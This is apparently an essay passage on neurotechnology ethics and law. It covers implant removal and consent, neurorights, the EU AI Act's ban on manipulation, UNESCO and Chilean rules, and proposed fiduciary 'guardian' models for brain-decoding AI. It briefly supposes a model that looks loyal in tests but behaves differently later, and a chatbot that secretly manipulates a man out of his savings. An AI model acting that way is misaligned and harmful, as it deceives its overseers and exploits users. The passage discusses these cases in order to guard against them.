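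Gilbert and colleagues argue that consent to an implant does not cover its later removal. On their view, Leggett and the device had become a new "symbiotic person", whose consent the doctors also needed. They add that a patient may refuse removal even if the implant becomes infected. Requiring fresh consent is sensible because removal is a separate operation. The idea of a new person is less useful because it leaves unclear whether she would still be bound by the old person's contracts or marriage.

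In 2024 Guido Cassinadri and Marcello Ienca used the extended mind thesis to reach a similar conclusion. Because Leggett was permanently connected to the device, trusted it, depended on it and used its information in her decisions, they argued that it was part of her mind and that removing it against her wishes violated her rights to mental integrity and psychological continuity. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* suggests more broadly that a right to mental integrity might protect the implant itself.

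This argument has the same weakness that Heinrichs found in Levy's strong parity principle. Even if a device is part of someone's mind, it may not matter as much as brain tissue. Leggett's loss was serious because she could not replace what the device did for her, and that would be true even if the device were only a tool.

Treating an implant as part of its user also raises a problem when the implant manipulates her, since a part of her could hardly violate her rights. In *The Right to Mental Integrity*, Cassinadri (2025) responds by proposing layers of protection, in which the biological person's mind is protected more strongly than the combined system when the device manipulates the person. A patient could then claim a right to keep a helpful implant and still be protected from a harmful one.

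Zhao and Lin make a more modest proposal for regular conversations about consent, continued ethical review, and a way for people to leave a study without giving up their implant. They accept that a participant's original consent may have been valid, but deny that it settles whether doctors may remove the device years later, because nobody could have known beforehand what depending on it would be like. They compare the original agreement to an advance directive, which doctors do not normally enforce against a competent patient who has changed her mind.

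But a right to refuse surgery doesn't guarantee batteries, repairs or software. Some of the writers reviewed by Vooijs and colleagues think researchers must keep supporting participants who benefit, while others worry that lifelong support would make trials too expensive to run. Setting money aside before the first operation would help, but it would also mean fewer or smaller trials. The problem is just as serious for interfaces that only read the brain, such as Leggett's.

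### What the European ban covers

Bublitz and Merkel wanted the law to presume that direct interventions without consent are illegal, but the European Union's AI Act does not work this way. One of its bans, Chaudhuri (2025), in *Playing with the Brain*, notes, has applied since February 2, 2025. Algolia's *Article 5*, which reproduces the provisional wording, sets out the conditions:

1. An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
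2. Their aim or effect is to distort someone's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm, or is likely to.

*Recital 29* in the Act's preamble says that "machine-brain interfaces" and virtual reality could make manipulation easier because they give more control over the stimuli a person receives. It also covers techniques that people notice but cannot "control or resist". Bublitz and Merkel worry about the same loss of control, but the Act addresses it however the influence reaches the person, and only if significant harm is likely, whether or not the company intended that harm.

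The ban therefore depends mainly on effect. Consent is relevant to an exception for lawful medical treatment, where the recital gives explicit consent as an example of the standards doctors must meet. Sarah could not perceive the bursts, but they were part of a treatment she had agreed to. Many of today's stimulators may fall outside the ban anyway, because a device that only follows a doctor's fixed rule may not count as an AI system.

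### UNESCO, Chile and proposals for Europe

The recommendation on neurotechnology that UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2025 relies much more on consent. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, people should be free to choose at any time whether to use neurotechnology. A guide from UNESCO's national commissions in Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom adds that consumer devices such as glasses with neural sensors should have simple opt-out features. Such features are easy to provide for glasses but much harder to provide for an electrode that is keeping someone well.

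The recommendation is not legally binding. It addresses a kind of technology, so whether it applies depends partly on the route, but it also covers eye-tracking and heart-rate data when they can reveal a person's mental state. Inside Privacy reports that it asks governments to ban marketing during sleep and the manipulative use of neural data in recommender systems. A device that only reads the brain could break the second ban.

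A 2021 amendment to Chile's constitution requires science and technology to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and requires lawmakers to give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it. Among the laws discussed here, it comes closest to singling out the brain, although it covers reading from the brain as well as writing to it. It leaves the conditions for using the technology, including any rules on consent, to ordinary legislation.

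In *Recommendations to the European Commission on Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Jotterand, Pouliquen and colleagues, a group that includes members of a bioethics institute and a think tank, ask for further measures. They want stricter rules for riskier devices, interfaces included in the planned Biotech Act, and a clear legal line between treatment and enhancement. They also want the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights to protect "identity integrity", which covers both a person's psychological continuity and their identity as a living body. These proposals depend mostly on the type of device and its purpose. The line between treatment and enhancement would do little to protect a patient like X, whose device was treating her when it made her euphoric.

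The table applies each text to two invented cases. In one, an algorithm secretly makes a patient happier through her implant without harming her. In the other, a chatbot secretly manipulates a man into losing his savings. The answers are interpretations, since no court has ruled on such cases.

| Text | Secret, harmless lift in mood | Ruinous manipulation by a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not banned, because there is no significant harm | Banned |
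| UNESCO recommendation | Contrary to it, because she did not agree | Mostly outside it, unless the chatbot uses data about his mental state |
| Chile's constitution | Probably contrary to it | Perhaps contrary to its protection of mental integrity |
| Proposals by Jotterand and colleagues | Probably a breach of identity integrity | Mostly outside them |

Other laws would protect the first patient in most countries, because doctors generally may not change a treatment in secret. But the AI Act's ban would not cover an influence that Douglas's moral right clearly would.

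### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and doctors owe special duties to the people they serve, partly because those people can't easily check their work. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) want AI systems that interpret brain signals to meet similar "fiduciary" duties. A duty of loyalty would forbid putting a company's profit ahead of the user. A duty of care would require testing, monitoring and support for the user's own decisions, and a duty of confidentiality would limit who sees the brain data.

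In their design, one model decodes the signals and proposes an action, and a separate "guardian" model blocks any action that breaches the duties. In their example, a system controlling a paralyzed person's robotic arm might detect the brain preparing to reach before the person is aware of deciding to. The guardian would let the system become more responsive, but would not let the arm move until the conscious intention appeared. A similar check could have stopped X's device from switching circuits.

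Bhattacharjee and colleagues justify the duties by saying that users cannot see whether a system has understood them. That claim is too strong for someone like Casey Harrell, who reads his decoded words and corrects them, but it is true of a patient whose stimulator acts without her noticing. They also want outside inspections and legal penalties, because a model could learn to look loyal in tests and behave differently later, and a company short of money could weaken the safeguards.

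What loyalty requires is harder to say when the stimulation changes what a patient wants. If X enjoys her euphoria and asks for more, a loyal device could follow her request or protect the interests she had before. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest letting users overrule the AI. This works well for a robotic arm, but it would allow X's device to keep stimulating her. A doctor would face the same dilemma but could discuss it with her.

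### Whether the mind needs new rights

Ienca and Andorno proposed four "neurorights" in 2017: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Bublitz replied that new rights are not conceptually necessary, because privacy, bodily integrity and freedom of thought already cover the main threats. In *Protecting the mental realm*, Istace (2023) also wants lawyers to examine existing rights first. He argues that the law should protect the mind whatever the means of interference, because some digital marketing may currently threaten people's minds more than neural devices do.

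Existing rights can support strict rules. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* calls for a halt to such implants on the basis of the established rights to privacy, health and mental integrity. Elizalde Carranza examines how the AI Act's bans could apply to neurotechnology. But Istace concedes that courts have decided almost no cases on freedom of thought, so nobody can be sure how much protection it gives. A new right would be just as uncertain at first, because courts would not yet have interpreted it.

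A more serious objection is that some of the proposals are vague. In Derek Parfit's account of psychological continuity, the most influential in philosophy, a person continues to exist if enough memories, beliefs, intentions and other mental connections carry over from day to day. Enough means at least half the number that carry over in nearly every actual person's life. Ligthart and colleagues doubt that the brain stimulation now being studied for offenders would break enough connections to take a person below that threshold. Removing Leggett's implant presumably didn't either, since she still had her memories and mourned the device. If the right protects continuity in Parfit's sense, it would hardly ever apply.

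Ligthart and colleagues also consider narrative identity, the story through which people understand their lives as their own. This concept fits Leggett's loss much better, but divorce or being laid off can disrupt that story too, so the law would still have to define which disruptions are wrongful.

Writers also disagree about whether mental integrity means control over one's own mind or freedom from mental harm. Cassinadri says an interference violates mental integrity only if it lacks consent, bypasses reasoning and causes mental harm. Under his definitions, secretly cheering someone up could violate their cognitive liberty but not their mental integrity. He separates the two rights more clearly than most, though a court would still have to decide what counts as mental harm. A rule that every mood stimulator must have a pause control and a record the patient can read would be easier to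 enforce than any of these rights and would not require a theory of the self.
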